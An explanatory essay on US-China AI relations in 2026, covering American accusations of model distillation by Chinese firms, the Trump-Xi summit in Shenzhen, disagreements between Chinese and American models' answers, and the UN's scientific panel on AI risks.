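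The dispute over distillation is about facts. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies said developers shared paid subscriptions and sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own work.

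Neither side can easily settle the dispute about distillation alone, because American companies have records of the accounts that queried their models, but only the Chinese companies know what they did with the answers. The two governments still agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel about two weeks after the advisory, and that agreement did not depend on who was right about distillation.

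The accusations have probably done more harm to joint research. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess the safety of a model they cannot use, but the Asia Society warns that officials in Washington may see requests for access as an attempt to get American technology. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Companies refuse such requests because they fear what a rival would do with the model, and that fear would remain even if both countries' models gave identical answers about Taiwan.

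Divergence between models comes up once in this dispute. In an April memorandum, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that copiers could remove the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But the four American commitments listed in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) all concern copying, not political answers: sharing information with companies, helping them coordinate, developing defences and looking for ways to hold foreigners accountable. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open-weight models.

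### The leaders in Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi wanted their countries to coordinate against AI security risks. Trump rejected global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

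BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI. China's official account, published by Xinhua, does not mention any such agreement, so the report is best treated as unconfirmed. According to that account, Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". George Chen, a consultant interviewed in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that an easy success could build trust.

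According to Xinhua, the leaders also discussed Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support its independence. Taiwan is among the subjects on which Chinese and American models disagree most. The leaders discussed it at the same meeting as AI safety, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that either subject held up the other.

### Whether the models' answers played a part

The Straits Times' list of AI disputes before the September summit includes military risks, distillation, chips and regulation, but not differences between models' answers. Those differences seem to come up between the two governments mainly as an accusation, as in Kratsios's memorandum and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks about "adversary AI". A government that already distrusts a rival can cite a censored chatbot as one more reason for distrust. If DeepSeek answered questions about Tiananmen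 accurately, American officials could no longer make that argument, but they would still have their arguments about chips and copying.

Public statements may not reveal subtle effects, such as a slanted translation that an analyst fails to notice. The record also covers little more than two years, and officials have only recently begun to rely on language models. The record can show that divergence was not a visible obstacle, but not that it had no influence on what officials thought.

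Rivalry is also only a partial explanation. The two countries were rivals in Lima and Washington, where they reached agreements, as well as in Geneva, where they did not. Those agreements imposed few burdens and required neither side to slow down. Safety proposals that would slow one side more than the other have fared worse. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation with China on slowing AI development, but also for keeping the chip controls. China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News.

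### Scientific panels and agreed facts

Governments would have less to argue about if they accepted the same account of AI's risks. The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to provide one. The panel's 40 members come from all of the UN's regions, and its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes the panel's first report, which it presented in Geneva in July 2026.

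Rivals could check some of the panel's findings. For example, it reports that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, and that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

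That restraint did not persuade the United States. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate, an argument about authority rather than any finding. At the Geneva meeting, the European Union's representative stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline, while the American representative spoke about adoption and economic growth. No government seems to have formally accepted or rejected the report's individual findings.

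Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the two bodies is not fully independent confirmation. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, supported the 2026 edition. The United States supported the first edition but not this one. Support means nominating an expert to advise the writers, and does not commit a government to the conclusions. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, China has adopted at least some of the report's vocabulary.

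Chinese and Western scientists can agree on the dangers of AI when they meet without their governments. The Asia Society notes that Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two of China's best-known computer scientists, signed statements on AI "red lines" alongside Western colleagues. None of the Chinese experts involved has the authority to negotiate for Beijing.

Governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, so each country knows which findings the others have accepted. An AI panel could try the same with a few narrow findings, such as how well particular models can break into a computer network. But the United States approved several of these summaries and still left the Paris Agreement twice, because accepting the science did not settle who should bear the cost.
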